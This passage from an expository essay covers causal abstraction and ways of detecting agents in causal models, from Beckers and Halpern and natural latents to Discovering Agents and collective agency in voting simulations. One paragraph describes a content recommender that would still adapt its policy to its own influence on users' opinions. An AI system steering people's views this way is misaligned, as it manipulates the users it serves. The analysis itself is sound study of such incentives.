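Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the 2017 test accepts models that nobody would call abstractions. Their simplest example has two unrelated models, each in one particular state with probability 1, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. If $\tau$ sends every state of one model to the actual state of the other, the two routes agree. The same holds in the other direction, so a model of a kettle and a model of the Norwegian economy could each count as an exact transformation of the other.

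Allowing any choice of $\omega$ is also a problem, because it can make even total cholesterol pass the test. Suppose $\omega$ translates diet A as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 250", and diet B as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 100". The two routes now agree for both diets, but only because the translation already contains the risk for each diet.

Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of stricter definitions. The main restrictions are:

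- The test has to hold for every probability distribution over the background conditions, so that nobody can pass it by choosing a convenient one.
- $\tau$ has to determine $\omega$. Setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 fixes the total, but the intervention itself doesn't set the risk. Its only permitted translation is "set the total to 200", and total cholesterol fails again.
- $\tau$ has to reach every high-level state. Otherwise the high-level model could include possibilities with no low-level counterpart, and so contain more detail than the system it is supposed to simplify.
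- In the strictest version, which they call *constructive abstraction*, every high-level intervention must be available and each high-level variable must come from its own separate group of low-level variables.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also avoids a free $\omega$, by using one map that determines how the effects of interventions carry over. It still treats probabilities as fundamental, whereas Beckers and Halpern want a definition that depends only on the equations.

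The strictest version, constructive abstraction, excludes some reasonable descriptions. For example, we can compute a falling object's kinetic and potential energy from its mass, velocity and height. Both energies depend on the mass, so they don't come from separate groups of variables. Changing the mass alone normally changes both energies, but it translates into no high-level intervention, because any pair of energies is still possible with the new mass and a suitable velocity and height. Beckers and Halpern solve this by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities together. They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice, but they keep the weaker ones for cases like this.

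### Measuring the error of an approximate abstraction

Almost no description of a physical system as an agent will pass an exact test. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest requiring the two routes to agree only approximately, since a slightly wrong model with few variables may be more useful than a complicated correct one. Beckers and Halpern also leave approximation to later work. A natural way to do it is to choose a measure $D$ of the distance between two predictions and take the worst case over the allowed interventions:

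$$\text{error} = \max_{i}\; D\!\left(P^{\,i}_{\tau(X)},\; P^{\,do(\omega(i))}_{Y}\right)$$

With the two diets above, the best single prediction for a total of 200 is a risk of 175, which is wrong by 75 for both. Suppose instead that the available diets keep HDL between 45 and 55 when the total is 200. The risk is then between 235 and 265, so a prediction of 250 is wrong by at most 15. Whether an error of 15 is acceptable depends on what the doctor wants to decide.

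An investigator could also use the average error, but this can hide rare failures. If Mr Jones almost never gets new grass, a model that is wrong only about new grass will have a tiny average error. It would still be a poor model for deciding whether he is an agent, because new grass distinguishes him from a rain sensor.

For uncertain outcomes a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use throughout. If $P$ gives the true probabilities and $Q$ the model's, it is

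$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Divergence is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin. Suppose noise makes a NAND gate give the wrong output once in a thousand times. A high-level model with an error rate of one in a hundred has a divergence of only about 0.01 bits. But a model that gives errors zero probability has an infinite divergence, because errors do happen. By this measure, a high-level model of even a very reliable gate must give errors a nonzero probability.

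### Choosing among valid abstractions

A model can pass the test and still not be worth using. The low-level model passes when tested as an abstraction of itself, although it discards nothing. A model with one variable that can take only one value also passes the exact test. Its predictions are never wrong, but it is useless for answering any interesting question. Between these extremes there may be many valid models, and Rubenstein and colleagues give no criterion for choosing one.

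Wentworth and Lorell approach the choice by asking which concepts two observers are guaranteed to be able to translate. Alice and Bob agree on all the probabilities for two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but each explains them with a hidden variable of their own, which statisticians call a latent variable. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is one that Bob could compute from his, whatever his is. She can be sure if her variable $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

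- *Mediation*: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: one can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Anyone can measure it from a small region of the gas, and given the temperature, particle motions in one region carry almost no information about those in a distant region.

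This follows from the theorem that a variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. The mediating variable carries everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. If we can read $\Lambda$ off either of them alone, then they share $\Lambda$, so the mediating variable must contain it. Bob's variable is a mediator because it explains how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related, so it determines Alice's.

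Conversely, natural latents are the only variables with this guarantee, as long as Alice's variable, like Bob's, has to mediate. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, since $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. He could equally use $X_2$. For Alice's variable to be computable from his in both cases, it must satisfy redundancy.

The theorem also holds approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell give an example with numbers. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side nearly satisfies redundancy, because both batches will have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen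 only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the first. The general bound is

$$\epsilon_{\text{mediation}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{redundancy}} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. Bob may describe the coin by its shape or its centre of mass instead. If his description accounts for whatever the two batches have in common, it also has to settle the majority side almost completely.

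A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose Monday and Tuesday are each either wet or dry, their weather matches 80% of the time, and all four combinations happen. A variable that one can compute from either day alone must then have the same value for every combination, and a constant doesn't explain why the days tend to match. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some feature is certain to be the same in both parts and accounts for the whole connection between them.

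Alice and Bob also have to agree on the observations and on how to divide them into $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the problem of choosing variables remains. The two conditions are about probabilities, which don't determine the effects of interventions, so a natural latent still has to pass the test with $\tau$ and $\omega$.

Even so, natural latents could make the choice of a high-level model less arbitrary. If someone's goal were a natural latent between her behavior at home and her behavior at work, any observer who could explain the connection between the two would have the information needed to work out her goal. Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples are coins, dice, gases and slowly changing random processes, so whether goals have this property is still open.

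### Putting both levels in one model

So far the two levels have been separate models with a map between them. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) seek a single model that contains both, and they show why an ordinary causal graph is inadequate. Suppose $X$ is the list of the energies of all the particles in a gas, $Y$ is their average, and $Z$ is the reading of a slightly noisy thermometer that responds to the average. If we know the average, learning the individual energies gives us no more information about the reading. The same is true of learning the average when we already know the individual energies, because we can compute it from them. The obvious graph, $X \to Y \to Z$, represents the first fact but not the second. No other graph over these variables represents both while also showing that the reading depends on the gas.

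Their alternative starts from a list of independent sources of randomness, such as a red die, a blue die and a green die. Every variable is a function of these sources, and its *history* is the smallest set of sources that determines it. The history of the red die's score is just the red die, while the history of the sum of the red and blue scores contains both dice. This definition applies to the sum in the same way as to the individual scores, even though the sum is a function of them.

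Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have nothing in common. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the variables being independent whatever the probabilities of the sources are. If someone tosses two fair coins, whether they match is independent of how the first one landed, but not structurally independent, because both histories include the first toss. The independence disappears if the second coin is even slightly biased.

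Histories also order variables. One variable comes strictly before another if its history is only part of the other's, so the red die comes before the sum. If the sources are the particles' energies, the complete list of energies and their average have the same history, so neither comes before the other. This fits the ordinary view that the temperature of a gas is not a later effect of its particles. Similarly, a model could include both a person's neurons and her decision without treating the decision as a separate, later effect of the neurons. But knowing that two variables share a source of randomness isn't enough to predict what happens when someone intervenes on one of them, so the test is still necessary.

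### Could a rock be an agent?

If we can choose $\tau$ freely enough, we may be able to find any high-level model in any physical system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the best-known version of this argument in 1988. A rock's exact physical state is always changing, as it warms, cools and loses atoms. We could label its state at noon "red", at 12:01 "green", at 12:02 "amber" and at 12:03 "red" again. Under this map, the rock goes through the cycle of a traffic light. The same method works for any finite sequence of states, so the rock would appear to run every program, including one that describes a mind.

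David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the map covers only what actually happened to the rock. A real traffic light would also have responded correctly if someone had pressed the pedestrian button, but Putnam's map doesn't specify what state the rock would then have been in. In the terms used here, the list of interventions contains only "do nothing", as with the kettle and the Norwegian economy. Chalmers saw that requiring the map to cover what would have happened in other circumstances wasn't quite enough, since a rock containing a clock and a dial could meet that requirement for simple programs. He therefore added that the separate parts of a program's state must correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction includes much the same condition.

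Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a form of the problem that these replies don't fully cover. Researchers who want to know how an artificial neural network works often look for a simple algorithm that abstracts it. They use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-describes the activity of a layer of neurons in new coordinates, and then assign each variable of the algorithm its own coordinates. To test the map, they run the network on one input, replace some of these coordinates with their values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions, called interchange intervention accuracy, is one way to measure the error of an approximate abstraction.

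Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task. They need some further assumptions, mainly that:

- there are only countably many possible inputs;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in the right order.

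They consider these reasonable for real networks.

Their experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task at all. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and has to name the receiver. The algorithm for this task checks the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights. In a simpler task, comparing pairs of numbers, the match with a random network was over 80%.

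An untrained network preserves the sentence in scrambled form but has no algorithm for finding the receiver of a gift. A powerful enough map can unscramble the sentence and determine what to change to get the desired output, so the computation happens in the map. These maps pass a test with interventions, so they meet Chalmers's first demand. They meet the demand for separate parts only in the new coordinates, because each coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer.

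Requiring each variable to come from its own group of neurons would block this, but it is probably too strict, because networks often spread information over many neurons. A common compromise is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the coordinates but can't do much computation. With linear maps, the largest model tested came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained, so the restriction separates a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't. But some networks seem to store information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and say there is no principled way to balance the map's simplicity against its accuracy.

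The dilemma seems less serious for someone testing a particular claim than for someone who wants a general theory. She can choose the kind of map before looking at the results, and test the map on interventions she didn't use to find it. She can also try the same kind of map on a system that shouldn't pass, such as a random network or a rock. If this control does as well as the candidate, the kind of map is too flexible for its fit to count as evidence. The map from a laptop's voltages to digits meets this standard, since an engineer can write it down without knowing what the program will print. Putnam's map doesn't, because he had to decide which sequence he wanted the rock to go through before he could write it down.

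### Whether the high level has causes of its own

A valid abstraction lets us talk about high-level causes in a modest sense. For a sealed container of gas, "raising the temperature increases the pressure" is meaningful because every allowed way of raising the temperature has this effect. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) make the bolder claim that some causes exist only at the high level.

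Their example is a simulated creature that lives on a small grid and moves left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. It chooses correctly 97.7% of the time. Its brain can be described at a low level as 72 elements, nearly all simple logic gates, or at a high level as seven parts: two sensors, three hidden elements and two motors. One high-level step takes four steps of the gates.

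They analyze it with integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, $\Phi$, measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another in a way that would be lost if one cut the system at its weakest point. In the state they examined, $\Phi$ was 0.213 for the three hidden elements, but only 0.032 for the 43 gates that make them up. They conclude that the high-level system is more autonomous than its own components. (The sensors and motors don't influence the hidden elements in both directions, so by this measure they belong to the creature's surroundings, which is a surprising place to put a boundary.)

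They also looked for the cause of a single action, "move left", in which one motor is on and the other is off. At the level of the gates, one output gate was on because both its inputs were on, and the other was off because one of its inputs was off. These separate causes don't explain why the two outputs occurred together. At the high level, the previous state of one sensor and two hidden elements was a cause of the combination.

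Albantakis and colleagues accept that the gates fix everything that happens at the high level, but they argue that a complete record of what happened is not an account of what caused what. The opposing view, which they associate with the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, is that high-level causes can add nothing because the gates already fix everything.

Albantakis and colleagues' argument depends on their definition of a cause, which a reductionist needn't accept. She can also point out that one high-level step covers four steps of the gates, so the comparison is between different lengths of time. When they traced the gates' causes further back, they found that many ran through the output gates of the three hidden elements. A reductionist could say that this shared history explains why the two motor outputs occurred together, without any extra high-level cause. The values of $\Phi$ don't settle the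 dispute either, because the system was too large to check every possible grouping of gates, and another grouping might score higher than the one they chose.

The two sides would predict the same movements by the creature after any change to its gates, so an investigator can look for an agent in the high-level model without deciding which side is right.

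## Showing that the high-level model contains an agent

A valid abstraction need not contain an agent. Models of a gas's temperature and pressure, or of a pocket calculator's arithmetic, can also pass the test with $\tau$ and $\omega$. To show that the high-level model contains an agent, the investigator has to find a variable in it that takes its value because of the consequences that value would have.

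### An action that depends on its own effects

Scott Garrabrant's post *(A → B) → A* is named after what he calls the type of agency. A function's type specifies its input and output. If $A$ is the set of available actions and $B$ the set of outcomes, a function of type $A \to B$ gives an outcome for each action. A function of type $(A \to B) \to A$ takes such a function as input and returns an action. The $\arg\max$ in the textbook picture of a decision is an example, since it takes in the reward for every action and returns one of the actions. Garrabrant also reads the arrows as causes, so that an action happens because it has a certain consequence.

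A system can have the type $(A \to B) \to A$ without being an agent, because a function of that type can ignore its input. For example, a light switch jammed in the "on" position returns "on" whatever the two positions would lead to.

At the other extreme, no agent can respond to every difference in the consequences. If a heater's switch has two positions, and each can leave the room warm or cold, there are four ways for the outcome to depend on the position. The agent has only two positions to choose from, so it must make the same choice in at least two of the four cases. Garrabrant thinks some loss of information like this is necessary for games between agents to make sense. Each player chooses an action based on how it would affect the outcome, and that effect depends on what the other player does. Without any loss, this cycle could produce a contradiction.

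Wentworth expressed the formula in causal graphs in January 2020. He removes the apparent arrow from the outcome back to the action by separating the outcome from the model of how it depends on the action. The action depends on the model, which exists before anyone acts, and the outcome depends on the action, so the arrows don't form a loop.

His example is an investor who can stake anything from 0 to 1 dollar. He gives no rate of return, so suppose that the payout is 1.5 times the stake. If she stakes $a$, her net gain is

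$$1.5a - a = 0.5a$$

so she stakes the full dollar and gains 50 cents. Now suppose somebody guarantees a payout of $1.50 whatever she stakes. Her net gain becomes $1.5 - a$, so she stakes nothing and gains $1.50.

Before the guarantee, a machine that always stakes one dollar would make the same stakes and receive the same payouts as the investor, so we couldn't tell them apart from a record of past rounds. A one-dollar stake already paid out $1.50, so the guarantee changes only what would happen with smaller stakes. The investor responds to that change, while the machine goes on staking a dollar.

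The investor can respond to the guarantee only if she knows about it. If she doesn't, she would behave exactly like the machine, so an investigator who sees no change has to check whether she knew. Wentworth assumes that the agent's model matches the real one, much as game theorists usually assume that players know the rules, and he treats a mismatch as a failure of the abstraction.

### A detector that responds to a missing arrow

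The investor is an agent by assumption. Wentworth also wanted to build something like her from ordinary parts, but he got only as far as the outlier detector.

Suppose ten thermometers, each accurate to within 0.1 degrees, hang in a tank of water. A lamp lights if any reading is more than one degree away from the middle of the others. In normal use the readings never differ by more than 0.2 degrees, so the lamp stays dark. If the water is at 20 degrees and somebody forces one thermometer to read 25, the lamp lights.

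In the low-level model, the lamp's circuit only compares ten numbers. The high-level model has an arrow from the water to each thermometer, and the lamp lights when one of those arrows is missing. Forcing a thermometer to read 25 removes its arrow, because the reading no longer depends on the water. The high-level model is only approximate, since forcing the thermometer to read 20.05 would also remove the arrow but wouldn't light the lamp.

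The lamp responds only to changes in how other variables work. It has no effect on the water or the thermometers so, unlike the investor, it can't respond to a change in its own effects.

### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) generalise the comparison between the investor and the machine into an experiment for finding systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is such a system, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay that size if the pipe were wider.

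Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It goes left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

Changing the ice or the usual place of the cheese changes the better direction:

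| Chance of ending up where it headed | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

The model has three ordinary variables: the direction $D$, the position $X$ and whether the mouse gets the cheese, $U$. Each also has a mechanism variable, which Kenton and colleagues write with a tilde. $\widetilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy, $\widetilde{X}$ is how slippery the floor is, and $\widetilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be. Mechanisms can affect one another in this model, unlike in most causal models. An arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$ means that the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese tends to be.

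We can tell the two kinds of variable apart in practice by putting the same mouse through many trials. If we move the cheese in every trial, we change a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change. If we move it in a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning, we change only an ordinary variable, and the mouse will still go to the old place.

The experiment has two stages. The investigator first holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. If it does, she draws an arrow. She repeats this for every pair of variables, including the mechanism variables.

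She then tests each arrow between mechanisms by cutting some of the ordinary connections. For the arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$, she first removes any further effects of getting the cheese. The policy still responds to the usual place of the cheese, because the model had no such effects to begin with. Next, she stops the direction from affecting the position. The policy no longer responds, because the choice of direction has become pointless. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow with both of these properties *terminal*. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of something the agent values for its own sake to the mechanism of a decision, so $U$ is a utility variable and $D$ is a decision.

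The arrow from $\widetilde{X}$ to $\widetilde{D}$ isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The position therefore matters to the mouse only as a means of getting the cheese.

The same method can uncover influence that a simpler graph omits. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. A change in how people's opinions react to the content would then change the predicted clicks, and through them the recommender's policy, so the recommender would still be adapting to its own influence on people.

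The full experiment grows quickly as variables are added. With ten variables that can each be on or off, there are 5,120 ways to set nine of them and watch the tenth. With twenty variables, there are over ten million ways to set nineteen and watch the last. In an Alignment Forum summary of *Discovering Agents*, which has the same title as the paper, Zachary Kenton (zac_kenton, 2022) suggests merging variables when there are too many. He expects that merging would not usually change whether the model contains an agent, but that it could change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions.

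### What the experiment takes for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds exactly the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility variable, its decisions can affect its own utility, and no two agents share a utility variable.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation. This requires that it learns about the change.
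- If several policies are equally good, the agent always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows pointing to them.
- The investigator can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way she likes.

No animal or firm satisfies the second assumption exactly, and nobody can satisfy the fifth for a bacterium. Weaker conditions are enough to find a decision. The model must include something that the decision affects and that matters to the agent, and the investigator must be able to make a change that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. But under these conditions the method may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

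The method counts two agents as one when they share a utility variable, as when a robot assists a human and both want whatever the human wants. It can also miss an agent. For example, a father might pay his daughter for tidying her room and care only about the room. His policy of paying affects the room, because she tidies in expectation of the money, but the payment itself comes too late to affect it. The method considers only the effects of the payment, so it would not classify him as an agent. One of Kenton and colleagues' own counterexamples has this structure.

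The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the mouse's policy still responds to the ice, and she will label the position as what the mouse values. If she leaves out a decision, its direct effects can appear to be decisions instead.

### Where the policy ends and the observation begins

A rain sensor doesn't adapt when Mr Jones plants grass that needs no watering. But if the engineers who designed it had known about such grass, they would probably have designed it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the sensor as an agent only together with the process that made it. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. A program with a frozen policy usually won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, but training would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects during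 training.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum summary, Ryan Carey objected that a physical system doesn't come with its variables already divided into policies and everything else. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again, and said his ideas about them were only half developed.

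Everitt's reply explains where the reflex's apparent purpose came from, but it doesn't fully answer Carey. The difficulty arises even with the investor. We can say that the guarantee changed her policy from staking a dollar to staking nothing, or that her policy was always "stake a dollar unless the payout is guaranteed" and hearing about the guarantee was a new observation. Her stakes are the same under both descriptions, but her policy changes only under the first. Whether the experiment finds an agent therefore depends on whether we count the news as an observation or as a change of mechanism.

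For repeated situations such as the mouse's, Everitt points to an appendix of the paper that derives the division from the ordinary variables. What the mouse learns over many trials belongs to its policy, and what it sees in the current trial is an observation. This rule is reasonable for a laboratory mouse but harder to apply to a person who makes a decision only once.

### Describing several agents as one

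In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a model with one agent is a valid abstraction of a model with several. They combine mechanism variables with the test for a valid abstraction, which brings them closer than Kenton and colleagues to Wentworth's original idea. Their framework has four parts.

Every ordinary variable has a mechanism node, as in the mouse example, and a separate set of equations governs these nodes. These equations can form a loop. Suppose two friends each choose between the opera and a football match. Both get nothing if they end up in different places. At the opera the first friend gets 2 and the second gets 1, and at the football these payoffs are reversed. Each friend's best policy depends on the other's, so a *solution* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, known as a Nash equilibrium. There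 are three here: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each chooses their own favourite with probability two thirds. The loop is only between the policies, and nothing that happens on the evening causes anything earlier.

**The rationality relation.** A *context* is a setting of all the mechanisms except the candidate agent's own. For each context, a rationality relation lists the policies that an agent with a given utility function might adopt. Under the "best response" relation, these are the policies with the highest expected utility. For the investor, the list contains only "stake 1" when the payout is 1.5 times the stake, and only "stake 0" when the payout is fixed. If the payout always equalled the stake, the list would contain every policy, because none would gain her anything. A candidate counts as an agent, relative to that utility function and rationality relation, if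 its actual policy is on the list in every context.

If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every policy maximizes it, so even the machine that always stakes a dollar would count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behavior differs between at least two contexts. This excludes the machine but not a variable that changes between contexts for no purpose, because the constant utility function still fits that variable. The definition is therefore informative only if the investigator has a more specific utility function to test.

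**Mechanized abstraction.** Each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables, and the high-level model may ignore some low-level variables altogether. As before, $\tau$ translates values and $\omega$ translates interventions, but the interventions are now changes to mechanisms. If $\tilde{y}$ is such a change, $V$ the low-level variables and $V^*$ the high-level ones, the condition is

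$$\mathbb{P}_{S(\widetilde{M};\,\tilde{y})}(\tau(V)) = \mathbb{P}_{S(\widetilde{M}^*;\,\omega(\tilde{y}))}(V^*)$$

Here $S$ is the set of solutions once the other mechanisms have adjusted to the change. Translating after the low-level agents have adapted must give the same set of probability distributions, one for each solution, as translating before the high-level agents adapt. The abstraction is *strong* if each possible setting of the high-level mechanisms results from some low-level change.

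This test does not always count two agents with a shared goal as one agent. Suppose two friends get 2 each if they both go to the park, 1 each if they both go to the café, and nothing if they miss each other. The low-level model has two solutions, both friends at the park and both at the café, because in either case neither friend can do better by switching alone. A single agent in control of both people would always choose the park, so the high-level model has only one solution and the abstraction fails. Kenton and colleagues' method would merge the two friends because they share a utility variable.

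If each friend instead assumes that the other will adapt to his or her choice, both go to the park, and it is valid to describe them as one agent. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how its members make decisions, even when their goals stay the same.

### An actor and a critic

The abstraction succeeds, for example, with an actor-critic program in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's goal is to minimize its prediction error. The program as a whole seems to pursue a high reward, although neither part has that goal.

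In Jørgensen and colleagues' version there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two states of the world, also 0 and 1. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the chances that each action leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the chances of a reward in each state. The critic's predictions are

$$Q(0) = (1 - s_0)\,r_0 + s_0\,r_1 \qquad Q(1) = (1 - s_1)\,r_0 + s_1\,r_1$$

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The critic predicts $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ for action 0 and $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.69$ for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If somebody swaps the effects of the two actions, the predictions swap too, and the actor takes action 0.

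The high-level model leaves out the critic and contains one agent, which takes the action with the highest expected reward. This agent makes the same calculation as the low-level model, so it takes the same action for every setting of the four probabilities. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the high-level model is a strong mechanized abstraction and that its single agent maximises reward. Kenton and colleagues had already drawn the same one-agent graph, but without arguing for it.

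The proof also resolves whether the program is trying to influence the state of the world. When the way the state responds to actions changes, in practice the critic adapts its predictions and the actor then changes its policy, so the program as a whole responds. The actor alone appears not to be trying to influence the state, because it responds only to the critic's predictions and its policy doesn't change if we hold the critic fixed.

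The high-level model can't be used to answer questions about tampering with the critic. If someone reversed the critic's predictions, the actor would take the worse action, but no high-level intervention corresponds to that change.

The result also requires the critic to predict correctly for both actions. Its goal alone doesn't guarantee this, because its error depends only on the action the actor takes. In the example above, a critic that predicted 0.27 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1 would lead the actor to take action 0. Its prediction for that action would be as good as possible, so the error would provide no signal for correcting the other one. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by writing the correct predictions for both actions into the critic's mechanism. A real program would have to learn them by trying both actions often enough.

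### When no agent can appear

Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions under which a high-level variable can't be a non-trivial agent. In their Proposition 16, these are:

- The high-level model is a strong mechanized abstraction.
- The translation of the variable's direct causes loses no information, so that different low-level values always become different high-level values.
- The low-level parts that make up the variable have *independent mechanisms*, which stay the same whatever happens to all the other mechanisms.

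The idea is that if the parts never change how they respond to their inputs, and the high-level model describes those inputs completely, then the whole can't change how it responds either.

Without strong abstraction, the high-level model could include contexts that nobody can produce. In a world where fixing the payout is impossible, someone could then claim that the machine that always stakes a dollar would stake nothing if the payout were fixed, and no experiment could prove them wrong.

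A turnstile shows why the translation must not lose information. Suppose it opens for red tickets but not for blue ones, and the high-level model records only whether a person has a ticket. If 90% of tickets are red, the turnstile opens for 90% of ticket holders, but if the ticket office switches to 10% red, the turnstile opens for only 10% of them. Its policy therefore changes in the high-level model, even though the turnstile follows the same rule throughout.

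The proposition includes the condition about independent mechanisms because a whole can adapt if its parts do. For example, the actor's policy changes with the critic's, so the proposition doesn't apply to it.

The proof also seems to need a condition that the proposition doesn't state, which is that the high-level inputs include everything the low-level parts respond to. For example, an actor might follow the fixed rule "take the action with the higher prediction" and receive the predictions as an ordinary input, so its mechanism never changes. If the high-level model leaves out the critic, the actor has no inputs in that model, so the translation can't lose information about them. The actor's choice still changes with the chances of reward, so it would count as a non-trivial agent.

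### Countries that vote on pollution

Few groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated groups come to it. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution, $Q$ is the world total and $a_{ci}$, $b_{ci}$ and $d_{ci}$ are positive numbers that differ between citizens. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's. The researchers intervened by reducing citizens' taste for pollution, $a_{ci}$, as a tax or a campaign might.

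The high-level model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same form as theirs. A neural network learned $\omega$, the translation from changes in the citizens' preferences to changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

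They compared three ways of voting. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments between citizens make it best for everyone to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. In median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. In the third system, a randomly chosen citizen decides alone. The errors are average differences between predicted and actual pollution, added up over the five countries:

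| Voting system | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG voting | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Jørgensen and colleagues interpret these errors as measuring how well each voting system turns a country's citizens into a collective agent. On this view, agency is a matter of degree, and a country with median voting is slightly less of an agent than one with VCG voting.

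The VCG result doesn't depend on the neural network. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the utility of one citizen, so the country behaves exactly like an agent with that total utility. The remaining error arises because the network learns imperfectly.

The evidence for median voting is weaker than the table suggests. In the high-level model, a country's pollution is

$$q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_c - \delta_c\,Q$$

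where $\alpha_c$ describes its taste for pollution and $\delta_c$ its dislike of the world total. The researchers estimated $\delta_c$ separately and let the network choose $\alpha_c$ for each intervention. But for any pollution levels at all, there is a value of $\alpha_c$ that gives exactly those levels, namely $2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$. A country that set its pollution by some pointless but predictable rule could therefore fit just as well. The network also receives the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, so the supposed taste of one country can depend on what foreigners want. A stricter test would compute each country's taste from its own citizens alone and then check whether it correctly predicts how the country reacts to the others.

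Under the random dictator, each country acts exactly like an agent once chance has picked the five dictators, because one person makes its decision. The high-level model still fails, because it gives each country one fixed set of preferences for each intervention, while the real preferences depend on who was picked. A high-level model with random preferences might do much better.

### Agents made from parts that are not agents

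The citizens in this simulation are agents from the start, and so are the actor and the critic. Jørgensen and colleagues explain how agents can combine into a larger agent, or fail to, whereas Wentworth asked how anything becomes an agent when none of its parts are agents.

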